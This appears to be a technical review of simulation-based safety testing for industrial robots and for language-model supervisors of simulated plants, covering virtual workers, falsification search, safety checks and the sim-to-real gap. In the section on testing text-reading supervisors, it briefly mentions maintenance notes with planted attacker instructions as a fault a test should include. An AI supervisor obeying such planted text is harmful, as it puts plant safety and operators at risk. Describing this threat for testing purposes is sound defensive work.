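Traditional industrial robots work behind fences. Where people and robots share a space, a laser scanner or light curtain detects anyone who approaches and sends a stop signal. The worker keeps walking while the sensor responds and the robot brakes. Suppose the sensor takes 0.1 seconds and the robot 0.4. At 1.6 metres per second, the approach speed that one safety standard assumes, the worker covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops. The worker's outstretched arm adds about another 0.8 metres. The detection zone therefore has to begin at least 1.6 metres from the robot's path, and further away if the worker can lean forward. A cell with a much smaller zone would pass in a simulator that stops the robot instantly.

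Some cells allow contact between robots and people if the force stays below a limit that depends on the body part. Slowing the robot down reduces the force, but a speed that is safe for an arm may not be safe for a head, and a robot carrying a heavy workpiece hits harder at the same speed. The simulator therefore has to estimate the force on each body part and account for the weight of the workpiece.

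### A virtual worker that provokes collisions

In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) simulated a robot that moves parts between the two sides of a U-shaped table. The requirement was that nobody could touch the robot while it was moving. They created three versions of the cell, each with a deliberate flaw.

Every 0.2 seconds, the virtual worker made one of 30 movements, each combining one of five ways of walking or turning with one of six postures. A run had eight movements, so there were about 656 billion (30⁸) possible sequences. The researchers explored them with Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences it has tried as branches of a tree. At each fork, the algorithm either tries a new movement or repeats an earlier one, favouring movements that led to danger and those it has seldom tried. The researchers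 took the algorithm from adaptive stress testing but removed the reward for probable actions, because they wanted to find hazards even when the worker's behaviour was unlikely. Their reward increased when the worker was closer to the robot and when the robot moved faster.

The table shows how many of ten attempts found the hazard, with up to 200 simulated runs per attempt. The last column shows results for a search variant that periodically commits to the most promising movement and continues from there.

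| Flaw | Random search | Tree search | Tree search with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner zone too narrow | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot's elbow too close to the light curtain | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers made the task easier by choosing a starting point at a suitable end of the cell for each flaw. A run lasted only 1.6 seconds, in which the worker could walk about 2.6 metres, so engineers who don't know where the flaws are would have to repeat the search from many places.

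Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, added force limits and a jointed arm. At every step, the program checked whether any position of the arm could reach the robot, including around a barrier, rather than searching over arm movements, which would have multiplied the number of sequences. The worker could now stand still, which brought the number of movements to 36. People who had not helped to develop the method designed six workplaces, each with one flaw. Both search methods had ten attempts per workplace, with up to 320 runs per attempt. The table gives the average number of runs and, in brackets, how many attempts missed the hazard.

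| Flaw | Random search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Opening for parts is too close to the robot's path | 37.4 (0) | 16.3 (0) |
| Sensor mat doesn't cover the sides of the cell | 203.4 (4) | 131.6 (1) |
| Reduced speed is safe for the arms but not the head | 115.8 (1) | 83.1 (0) |
| Robot sticks out too far to stop in time at a light curtain | 28.5 (0) | 14.9 (0) |
| Each of two laser scanners stops only its own robot | 174.3 (2) | 69.4 (0) |
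| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 71.1 (0) | 24.6 (0) |

Tree search missed one hazard in 60 attempts, and random search missed seven. In its one miss, tree search found a way to touch the robot that scored well but stayed below the force limit, and it kept returning to similar collisions. Nelder-Mead has the same problem with local minima.

The force estimate also ignored the direction of movement, so a contact could count as dangerous even if the robot was moving away from the worker. Huck and colleagues therefore leave it to a person to replay each collision and decide whether it is realistic.

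### Searching through plausible mistakes

A virtual worker that chooses a new movement every fifth of a second may not behave like a real factory worker. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) instead starts from the worker's normal task and searches for dangerous deviations from it.

In their example, a worker supplies parts to a robot, which machines them and loads them onto a driverless vehicle. The worker walks to the storage station, picks up a part, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down and waits again. This routine uses four different actions over six steps, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. The worker can also walk faster or slower and put the part in different places on the table. With five values each for the walking speed and the two table coordinates, every sequence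 has 5³ = 125 versions, which makes 512,000 behaviours in total. At ten seconds per simulation, testing them all would take 59 days.

Many of these sequences are impossible, such as those in which the worker puts down a part before picking it up. To exclude them, the researchers described the workflow as a state machine, a list of situations and the actions possible in each. Each situation specifies where the worker and the part are. This left 266 of the 4,096 sequences.

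The researchers ranked these by error distance, the smallest number of basic errors needed to turn the normal sequence into the given one. A basic error adds, omits or replaces an action, or swaps two neighbouring actions.

| Sequence | Possible? | Error distance |
|---|---|---|
| walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait | yes | 0 |
| walk, pick up, wait, walk, wait, put down | yes | 1 |
| walk, wait, wait, pick up, wait, wait | yes | 3 |
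| walk, put down, pick up, wait, walk, put down | no | – |

When there is no time to simulate every possible sequence, the search starts with the smallest distances, on the assumption that a worker is more likely to make one error than three.

A risk value r then measures how dangerous each moment of a run is. It depends on the robot's speed, its distance d in metres from the worker, the collision force F, and the force limit F_max for the affected body part.

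| Situation | Risk r |
|---|---|
| The robot is slower than a critical speed, typically 0.25 m/s | 0 |
| The robot is faster and does not touch the worker | e⁻ᵈ |
| The robot is faster and touches the worker | 1 + F/F_max |

A fast robot one metre away gives a risk r of 0.37, and at 0.2 metres the risk is 0.82. A collision at 84% of the force limit gives 1.84. Adding 1 for contact ranks every collision above every near miss, while the distance term guides the search before it finds a collision. A run's risk is the highest value of r during the run. In the experiment, a run was unsafe if its risk exceeded 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70% of the force limit. Subtracting r from 1.7 would give a robustness score.

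The search first simulated sequences at normal walking speed and with normal placement of the part. The researchers then used Nelder-Mead to vary speed and placement for individual sequences, with up to eight simulations each, to see whether the risk would rise above 1.7. They compared two ways of choosing the sequences for this stage with a purely random search. The table gives the average number of hazardous sequences found in ten attempts, with their average error distance in brackets.

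| Method | 300 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 17.2 (3.0) | 26.7 (3.1) |
| Highest risk first | 16.9 (2.6) | 34.0 (3.2) |
| Random choice weighted by risk | 11.9 (2.7) | 23.7 (3.0) |

Starting with the highest-risk sequences helped only when there were enough simulations. With 300 simulations, the first stage used 180, so 86 of the 266 sequences never ran. With 500, all of them ran, leaving 234 simulations for Nelder-Mead. Even with 300, this method found hazards closer to the normal workflow, and a worker is more likely to cause those. The weighted choice did worst because it spent too many simulations on low-risk sequences.

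The random search also chose from the 266 possible sequences, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the state machine. That benefit is probably larger, since about 94% of the original sequences were impossible.

All three studies assumed that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human behaviour. Huck and colleagues justify this by noting that industrial robots are usually pre-programmed, and they suggest assuming the worst case for effects that vary, such as the stopping distance. None of their experiments tested an AI controller.

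### When the robot's policy is learned

A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same input twice. Even if its learned policy always gives the same command for the same input, slightly different lighting or a part that lies a centimetre further left can change its movement. Engineers therefore have to repeat each worker behaviour many times. The search also becomes less reliable, because a high risk value may be due to chance.

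The scenario also needs to vary conditions that affect perception, including the worker's appearance, because the network may fail to recognise a crouching worker or a dark glove against a dark table. Combining the 512,000 behaviours with ten kinds of lighting and ten positions of the workpiece would give 51.2 million cases, before any repeats.

The safety layer can reduce this problem because the scanner and the stop function don't depend on the policy. Engineers can test them against the worst path and speed that the robot's fixed limits allow, instead of the path that the policy usually takes. One flaw in the 2020 study arose because the researchers had changed the robot's path, which left the light curtain too close to stop the robot in time. A learned policy could likewise change the robot's path from one run to the next.

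Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, applied falsification to learned policies for robot arms. Their public benchmark has eight tasks, according to its replication package: reaching a point, inserting a peg into a hole, balancing a ball, pushing a ball, catching a ball, opening a door, placing a cloth and stacking cubes. The researchers trained the controllers with several reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and DDPG. They then compared random sampling, Nelder-Mead and dual annealing (a relative of simulated annealing) as falsification methods. Each method had 30 attempts per controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt.

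Dual annealing found the most failures overall, although random sampling found one more than it did in two of the tasks with one of the controllers. Nelder-Mead, which had done best on two of the learned engine controllers, did badly here, probably because the robustness score had many local minima. The searches also found failures in well-trained controllers, and a high training reward did not guarantee that the arm would complete its task. No people were present in these tasks, so the results concern failed tasks rather than injuries.

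In tasks with so much contact, the simulator itself may cause a failure, for example by miscalculating how two objects touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits robot benchmarks for such errors. Its software stores the commands for every physics step so that researchers can replay a suspicious run exactly. Five robotics engineers also assessed videos of the simulations.

Newer robot policies, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *FATE-VLA* (2026) presents a test generation method for them that takes failures into account. The correct movement for such a policy is often hard to define. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), an overview of software testing in robotics, describes metamorphic testing for such cases. Testers compare two runs whose results should be related in a known way. For example, if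 a worker changes from a blue jacket to a grey one, the robot should keep the same distance from the worker.

### Mobile robots in industry

ANYbotics, a Swiss company, makes a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) tested two of the company's experimental navigation algorithms without using knowledge of their internal workings. They began with five simple layouts, such as two boxes or an L-shaped corridor, and the robot had to walk about ten metres through each. An evolutionary search then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

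| Algorithm | Tests | Reached the goal | Safety stop | Other, such as running out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 429 generated against A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | the same 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B | 422 generated against B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

The first two rows favour B because the search chose those tests to be hard for A. Comparing each algorithm on the tests generated against it is fairer, and B still leads by 68.3% to 40.3%. The improvement came from fewer safety stops, while the share of other failures rose slightly. Algorithm A had the most trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either went too close to an obstacle and triggered a stop, or looked for another route until time ran out.

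A safety stop counts as a failure here because the robot doesn't complete its inspection, though a person in its way would probably be unharmed. Frequent stops are still a warning that the controller relies on the safety layer to avoid collisions.

ANYbotics then used the method for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next version. The performance figures are confidential, but all eight engineers in a survey rated the method effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, though only three had used it themselves. Field tests of the current software also revealed two new types of failure, and the researchers then generated simulated tests for them. The obstacles never moved, and the engineers asked for moving ones, more irregular shapes and more realistic sensor noise.

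In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a wheeled robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics in a simulated warehouse with two workers. GPT-4.1 received a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement. It then generated a situation, gave each worker a task and chose the points they would walk through. After each run, it received the positions of the robot and the workers and revised the workers' paths, up to four times per situation. The baseline was a version without feedback or memory of earlier scenarios. The table shows the results for the collision requirement.

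| Route | Average distance to the nearest object, baseline | With feedback | Collisions with people, baseline | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 m | 0.67 m | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.72 m | 0.81 m | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.95 m | 0.39 m | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3.43 m | 1.43 m | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.23 m | 1.50 m | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Part of the improvement may come from keeping the best of five versions of each situation. The search also minimised the average distance between robot and worker over the whole run, which is a poor measure of collision risk. On route 4 this distance fell by more than half, but the number of collisions hardly changed. A worker who walks beside the robot throughout the run lowers the average more than one who steps in front of it for a second. The lowest distance in the run, or a risk value like that of Huck and colleagues, would be a better measure.

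The robot used Nav2, a conventional navigation program, but its behaviour still varied. Wu and colleagues repeated selected scenarios 30 times. In the scenarios that had scored best on the collision requirement, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5.6 between repeats. A robot can therefore react differently to the same scenario even without a learned policy, at least when the simulated people also react to the robot.

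### Do simulated workers behave like real ones?

A search for any possible injury only needs a simulated worker that can do whatever a real one could. Huck and colleagues based the first virtual worker's arm on measurements of a test person and took the walking speed from a safety standard. But a real worker could also run, trip or throw something, and Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow model leaves out detours in the worker's path. Even if a search finds no collision, these behaviours could therefore still cause one.

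Estimating how often injuries would occur requires much more realistic simulated workers, who make each mistake about as often as real ones do. The error distance ranks mistakes only roughly by likelihood. It treats skipping a wait and skipping a pick-up as equally likely, although an impatient worker is far more likely to skip the wait.

Wu and colleagues used HuNavSim, a program in which simulated people avoid obstacles, each other and the robot. Their measures cover the robot's movement, the number of collisions and the variety of the scenarios, but none compares the simulated workers with recordings of real ones. The eight collisions per run on route 3 are a reason to doubt that the simulated workers behave like real ones, because the robot needed only about 20 seconds for this route and most people would move out of its way after the first collision. The program may also have counted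 one long contact several times.

The ANYbotics engineers rated their tests 4.3 out of 5 on average for realism and relevance, and some recognised failures they had seen on real robots. These responses are useful evidence about obstacles but not about people.

A factory could collect better evidence by using its laser scanners to record how people walk past a working robot, then checking whether the simulated workers keep similar speeds and distances. The recordings would contain few dangerous mistakes, so engineers would still need to search for those in simulation.

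## What do simulated plants show about language models as operators?

Language models could take over the part of a control-room operator's job that involves reading measurements and alarms and choosing new targets. In simulated plants, the models sometimes found good targets or recovery actions in unusual conditions. They were mostly worse than conventional control at holding a plant steady, and in one test none of them identified a drifting sensor.

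### Designing a test for a supervisor that reads text

A learned controller receives a fixed list of measurements, and once trained it usually gives the same command for the same list. A language-model supervisor instead receives text, made up of its instructions, log entries, and the output of tools (programs it can call to read sensors or request actions). A test scenario needs to include all this text as well as faults in it, such as an hour-old log entry, a temperature without a unit, or a maintenance note in which an attacker has planted an instruction.

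The supervisor also acts less often. At one decision every five minutes, it makes only 12 per hour of plant time, but each requires a call to the model. At three seconds per call, the calls for a falsification search with 300 simulated hours would take three hours. Testers can therefore run fewer scenarios, although they have to run each one several times.

The repeats are necessary because the model may answer the same situation differently. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found the same serious failure in six of ten runs of one scenario. At that rate, a tester who ran the scenario once would have a 40% chance of missing the failure. Ten runs still give only a rough estimate, since six failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Reusing a random seed did not reproduce a run exactly in this study, so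 engineers need a record of the model's answers to replay a failure.

A supervisor's behaviour also depends on its prompt, model version and hosting company. Rosenthal asked the host to switch off the model's intermediate reasoning, but the host's software did not act on the request, so all the main results come from a model that reasoned before answering. Engineers should treat a supervisor with a new prompt, version or host as a new controller. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend fixing the model's exact version, logging it with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. They would accept an update if the model's actions still pass the plant's checks, even if its wording has changed.

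Testers also need a conventional baseline, because a language model adds nothing to a plant that already runs well with fixed targets. They also need a log of every proposal, including the rejected ones. Otherwise a language model whose bad proposals were all blocked would look as good as one that never made any.

### The distillation column

Rosenthal's July 2026 study meets most of these conditions. It is a single-author preprint, so its figures need independent confirmation. The simulated plant is a standard research model of a distillation column, which separates two liquids by repeatedly boiling and condensing them over 40 stages. The top product should be 99% lighter liquid, and the bottom product only 1%. The two purities are hard to control separately because adjusting one strongly affects the other.

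| Configuration | Purity targets | Controller that follows them |
|---|---|---|
| PID | fixed at the specification | PID |
| MPC | fixed at the specification | linear MPC |
| Language model | new targets every five minutes | linear MPC |
| Language model with check | new targets, each simulated before use | linear MPC |

Every five minutes, ordinary software summarises the column's state for the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which returns two targets and a reason for them. A short list of rules then rejects impossible targets, such as a top product with less of the lighter liquid than the bottom one. After a rejection, the model has two chances to correct its answer.

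The main comparison covered 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition away from normal operation. For each combination, Rosenthal ran four feed disturbances and one undisturbed scenario on two tasks, with ten seeds each. In the first task, the column starts with its heating and reflux still set for the normal feed and has to reach the specification. In the second, it starts at the specification and has to stay there. The error is the total deviation from both purity specifications over an hour. The ratios below compare the 95th percentile of this error, so they mainly reflect the bad runs.

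| Task | Model's error divided by MPC's | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the specification | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Holding it after a disturbance | 10.2 | 16.0 |

The MPC uses a linearised model of the column, which is accurate only near one operating point. According to Rosenthal, this is why the language model can help by choosing different targets when the column starts far from that point. Near that point, changing the targets mostly does harm.

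The model's advantage in the first task is less certain than its disadvantage in the second. About 416 of its 800 runs in the first task collapsed before the end, and if the comparison leaves those out, it overstates the model's performance. Both methods also had very large errors in that task, about 59 for the model and 162 for MPC, compared with 0.38 for MPC in the second task. Rosenthal did not include a nonlinear MPC or one that changes its tuning with the feed rate, and either might have matched the model.

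A second model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, was also worse than MPC at holding the specification, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. In the first task it completed only 33 of 800 runs, too few to confirm the advantage. The two models ran with different sampling settings, and only DeepSeek's model reasoned before its first answer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

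A language model working directly above PID controllers was also tested at the normal operating point. The table gives the accumulated error, which is the median of ten runs for configurations that include the model.

| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC alone | Model above MPC | Model above PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate +20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Feed rate −20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
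| Lighter liquid in feed +10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Lighter liquid in feed −10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

A plant that put this model above its PID loops would have done better to leave the targets alone in all four cases.

### Simulating each proposal 30 minutes ahead

In the fourth configuration, a program copies the column's current state and simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets. It checks the result against nine constraints on the two purities, the liquid levels at both ends of the column, physically possible flows and compositions, and actuator limits. If the simulated column breaks any of them, the program blocks the proposal and keeps the last target it accepted. If it has not accepted one yet, the run ends.

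Rosenthal tested the check at four operating points, again with five scenarios and ten seeds. The check limited the unchecked model's worst failure, which occurred when the feed was already large and rich and its rate rose by another 20%. The prompt told the model to minimise the accumulated error but did not define it. In six of ten runs, the unchecked model took the disturbed purity as its new target and followed the column further from the specification. The median error was 6.40 without the check and 0.49 with it.

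The check could not prevent the failure from starting because each early proposal moved the target only slightly, and the simulated column stayed within its limits for the next 30 minutes. By the time the program blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the column stayed off specification. Adding one clarifying sentence to the prompt worked better, eliminating the failure in all ten runs and reducing the median error to 0.13 without any check.

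The program blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks had little to do with the model. The top product's purity specification and upper safety limit were both 0.99. After several of the disturbances, the purity under the MPC settled 0.00004 to 0.0006 above this value, but the check tolerated an excess of only 0.000001. The simulated copy therefore started above the limit or crossed it almost immediately, and the program rejected even proposals to keep the specification unchanged.

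At the normal operating point, this happened in three of the five scenarios. The program accepted the first proposal in each run, before the disturbance arrived, and blocked the remaining 11. At a low feed rate with a rich feed, the purity exceeded the limit within 0.1 minutes of simulated time, before any disturbance. The first proposal was the specification itself, and with no earlier target to fall back on, all 50 runs ended immediately. Without the check, the model had performed well at this operating point.

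| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a proposal that was off specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run | 51 |

The 318 useful corrections did improve control. When the feed rate fell by 20%, for example, the median error was 0.061 with the check and 0.198 without it. But only 56 of the 590 blocks had a cause other than the upper purity limit, so at least 262 of the useful corrections depended on the target lying exactly on that limit. Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit, which he has not tested. This would stop the needless blocks, but it could let through many poor proposals that the check had caught by coincidence.

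The blocked runs also show a problem with the baseline. In the three affected scenarios, the target stayed at the specification, so the column should have performed as it did under MPC alone. But with the lower feed rate, its error was 0.061, compared with 0.021 under MPC alone. Something other than the model must have differed between the two configurations, perhaps the MPC's tuning. Testers can detect such differences by including a dummy supervisor that always returns the specification.

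### The drifting sensor in the timber kiln

The column's model always received correct measurements. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested language-model agents with a sensor whose readings gradually became wrong. The agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, according to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine. They had to diagnose faults and could request actions within set limits. When the moisture sensor began to drift, none of the tested models identified the fault. No alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

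The magazine's report does not name the models, list their tools or give the number of runs. The result therefore shows that this failure can happen, but not how often or whether a different model would avoid it.

It also leaves open whether the models or their tools were at fault. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent's tools determine how good it is, through what they let it see, and how dangerous it is, through what they let it do. A slowly drifting reading looks much like a reading from timber that is drying faster or slower than usual, so no model could reliably identify the drift from that reading alone. The model would need a second source of information, such as the kiln's water balance.

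Suppose a batch contains 50 tonnes of dry wood and starts at 60% moisture, measured relative to the dry weight. If the sensor now shows 18%, the kiln should have removed 21 tonnes of water. If exhaust air measurements show that it has removed 23 tonnes, the true moisture is 14%. A supervisor could find the sensor's error by comparing the two figures, but not from the moisture reading alone.

Engineers could tell the two explanations apart by repeating the test with and without the exhaust measurements, and by running a conventional program that calculates the water balance on the same data. If the program finds the drift and the language model doesn't, the problem is in the model. If neither finds it, the plant probably needs another sensor. The test should also include runs with a healthy sensor, because a model that always reports drift would otherwise get a perfect score.

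RISE is working on a related problem, the lack of context in industrial data. A reading of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The researchers therefore want to label each measurement with its unit, the sensor's location and the plausible range. This would help a model recognise an impossible value, but a sensor can drift a long way and still stay within its plausible range. The work is part of OTTO, a project that runs until April 2029 with 11.82 million kronor in funding, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

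### Recovering from a known fault

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a monitoring program has already identified the fault, which makes choosing a response easier. The study therefore begins after the step that failed in the timber kiln. One language-model agent chooses a state for the plant to move to, and another chooses the commands or targets to get it there. A simulator runs the actions, and ordinary software checks the result against the plant's limits. If the actions fail, the agents receive the reason and try again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

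The researchers ran ten trials per fault on two simulated plants, using two small OpenAI models. The first plant fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth, through either a main pump or a bypass. The second is a stirred-tank reactor with three PID loops, where the agents can change the targets for temperature, liquid level and feed flow.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
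| Tanks: failed pump, blocked pipe or leak | 10 of 10 for each | 10 of 10 for each |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling jacket | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but with the weakened pump it also switched on the main pump, which it was supposed to avoid. With the faulty sensor, it chose the bypass although the normal route still worked. In the reactor with the stuck valve, feedback did not help GPT-4o-mini, and every run whose first proposal failed ended with the fallback. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run with the same fault, but needed about two corrections per run.

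For a fouled jacket, the agents reduced the feed so that the reaction gave off less heat. An engineer could write this as a fixed rule. The published results only compare the two language models with each other, so they don't show that either is better than such a rule. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge in their tutorial that conventional logic is sufficient when the possible faults are few and well known. The method is also far too slow for an emergency stop. A recovery took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and the model, which is acceptable for a slow batch process.

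### Retuning a roll-to-roll line

In roll-to-roll manufacturing, a continuous sheet of film or foil runs over rollers, and the wrong tension can wrinkle or damage it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use a language model to retune the controller that regulates this tension. The model compares the line's behaviour with the simulator's and proposes new settings. In simulation, the settings must then stay within the motors' limits, improve performance, and keep the error small when the line's properties vary somewhat.

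The researchers deliberately gave the simulator incorrect properties, with errors they put at 8.3–50%. For example, its friction coefficient was 10 instead of 15, and its random disturbances were only a fifth as strong as those on the line. After two rounds of retuning, the typical tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a model predictive control (MPC) baseline. In a second task, where the line accelerated to ten times its starting speed, three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for MPC.

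The abstract refers to a lab-scale system, but the "real" line was a second simulation, and Li and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. They report one figure for each round, without the spread over repeated runs. The comparison with MPC may also be uneven, because the language model could learn from the line's errors between rounds. If the MPC kept its original tuning, part of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the language model.

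### One simulator, two uses

These studies use simulation for two purposes. Before deployment, engineers simulate whole runs under many conditions to learn how the supervisor tends to behave. This can reveal a pattern of poor decisions that develops over time, such as following a disturbed column away from its specification. During operation, a program simulates a single proposal from the plant's present state and decides whether to allow it. This check responds to the plant's actual situation, but it covers only a short time ahead and has to finish before the proposal is due.

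| Study | The model chooses | After a rejection | Plant and checking simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | two purity targets | last accepted target stays | same equations |
| Fault recovery | commands or targets | new attempt, then fallback | same equations |
| Roll-to-roll line | controller settings | new attempt | deliberately different properties |

The two uses are not independent safeguards if both rely on the same simulator, because one error in it can make both fail.

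Suppose the supervisor of a stirred-tank reactor proposes a higher feed rate. The coolant is at 300 K, and the tank must stay below 370 K. The simulator calculates that the tank must be 60 K hotter than the coolant to remove the extra heat, which puts it at 360 K, within the limit. But the real cooling jacket has lost 20% of its ability to transfer heat, so the difference must be at least 75 K, and the tank exceeds its limit at 375 K. Tests before deployment would have approved this behaviour, and the check during operation would approve it again, because the simulator doesn't account for the jacket's lost heat transfer.

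A wrong starting state has a similar effect. Rosenthal's program copied all 82 variables of the simulated column exactly, but a real column has sensors for only some of them, so software has to estimate the rest. In the timber kiln, a check that started from the drifting moisture reading would have simulated timber that was wetter or drier than the real batch. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, names this dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation of such systems.

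Engineers can look for the problem before deployment by using two different simulators, one in place of the plant and one for the check. They then count how many harmful proposals the check approves and how many good ones it blocks. Of the three studies in the table, only the roll-to-roll study uses separate simulators. Its inaccurate check could also block a good proposal. The researchers had already tuned the first controller to perform well in the check's simulator, and each new setting had to perform even better there. A change that improved performance on the line but not in that simulator would have failed the check.

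During operation, the program can repeat each check with a range of plausible plant properties. In the reactor example, a second simulation with 20% less heat transfer would have ruled out the higher feed rate. Vyas and colleagues also recommend comparing the plant's actual response with the predicted one during a slow change, so that the supervisor can stop the change if the two diverge. Neither measure helps much with an unmodelled fault that develops too quickly to interrupt. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can check actions only against faults that engineers have described in advance.

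## How does the real plant differ from the simulation?

A cooling jacket that has fouled since engineers last updated the simulator is one source of the simulation gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that are easy to confuse. One is the mismatch between the simulator and reality, such as a friction coefficient that is 30% too low. The other is the effect of that mismatch on a particular controller, which they measure as

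G = |J_sim − J_real|

Here J is the controller's expected total reward in a run. A small mismatch may cause a controller that works close to a limit to fail, even if a large one would hardly affect a more cautious controller. Engineers therefore have to measure the gap again whenever they change the controller, even if the simulator stays the same. G also compares averages, which can hide a rare, severe failure.

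### Sources of the gap

A simulator can have the right equation but the wrong value for a parameter. For example, a coating line simulator may take a roller's friction from the data sheet when the installed roller is 20% harder to turn. Some parameters are also difficult to measure, such as the heat transfer through a reactor's jacket while the reactor is running.

Missing physics is harder to repair because no parameter value can make up for an effect the equations leave out. Most robot simulators treat the arm as rigid, but a real arm bends and vibrates under a heavy workpiece. Simulators also simplify contact, often to a few points with a simple friction rule, so a peg that slides into its hole in simulation may jam in the real one.

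Simulated sensors often have random noise of a constant size, whereas the errors of real sensors depend on temperature, surfaces and movement, and may persist from one reading to the next. A depth camera above a bin of shiny castings may return no data along the edges of the parts, where it is needed to guide the gripper. Many simulators also let a motor produce the commanded force immediately and in exact proportion, but real drives respond late, do not respond to very small commands, and contain filters and current limits that the manufacturer may not disclose. A robot pressing a bearing into a housing may fail to respond to the first small corrections and then move too far.

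Delays matter most when something is moving. If a camera image takes 0.1 seconds to reach the controller and the conveyor runs at 0.5 metres per second, the part is 5 centimetres further along than the image shows. A delay can also make an otherwise harmless sequence of commands dangerous. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learning program in a power grid. If the program doesn't know how slowly the circuit breakers respond, it could switch several in quick succession and cause a short circuit.

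A simulator that once matched the plant becomes inaccurate as the equipment ages. Gears develop play and catalysts lose activity. A mobile robot's battery delivers less voltage, so the robot can no longer accelerate as hard as it does in the simulation.

People also intervene in ordinary production. For example, a shift leader might move an urgent order to the front of the queue, or an operator might open a bypass valve by hand. The controller then measures changes that its own commands didn't cause.

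Many commands must also satisfy execution rules that the simulator leaves out. A scheduling program may choose a job whose parts are waiting at the machine, but the factory's software blocks the job because the quality department hasn't released the parts. Conventional controllers further down may also delay or change a command. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers often do not provide details of this local logic, which makes it difficult to copy into a simulator.

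### False alarms and missed failures

A tester who relies on an imperfect simulator can make two errors. A false alarm is a simulated failure that cannot happen in the plant. For example, a simulator may let the feed concentration jump instantly, when in the plant a large mixing tank upstream would smooth out the change. A missed failure is a real failure that the simulator cannot show, such as foam rising into a tank's vent line when the simulator models only liquid. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 scenarios.

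| | Plant would pass | Plant would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation passes | 9,880 | 20 (missed failures) |
| Simulation fails | 20 (false alarms) | 80 |

False alarms waste engineers' time, and retraining a controller to avoid them may make it needlessly cautious. Engineers tend to discover false alarms because they examine each failed run before changing anything, but they don't examine 9,900 passing runs.

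Repeating only the failed scenarios on the plant would therefore reveal false alarms but no missed failures. To find missed failures, engineers have to repeat scenarios that passed in simulation, as far as this is safe. In the table, the simulator misses a fifth of all real failures, but these make up only 0.2% of its passes, so engineers choosing passes at random would need about 1,500 plant runs for a 95% chance of finding even one. It is more efficient to choose passes with a low robustness score and passes in conditions where engineers already doubt the simulator, although such a sample does not give the overall rate of missed failures.

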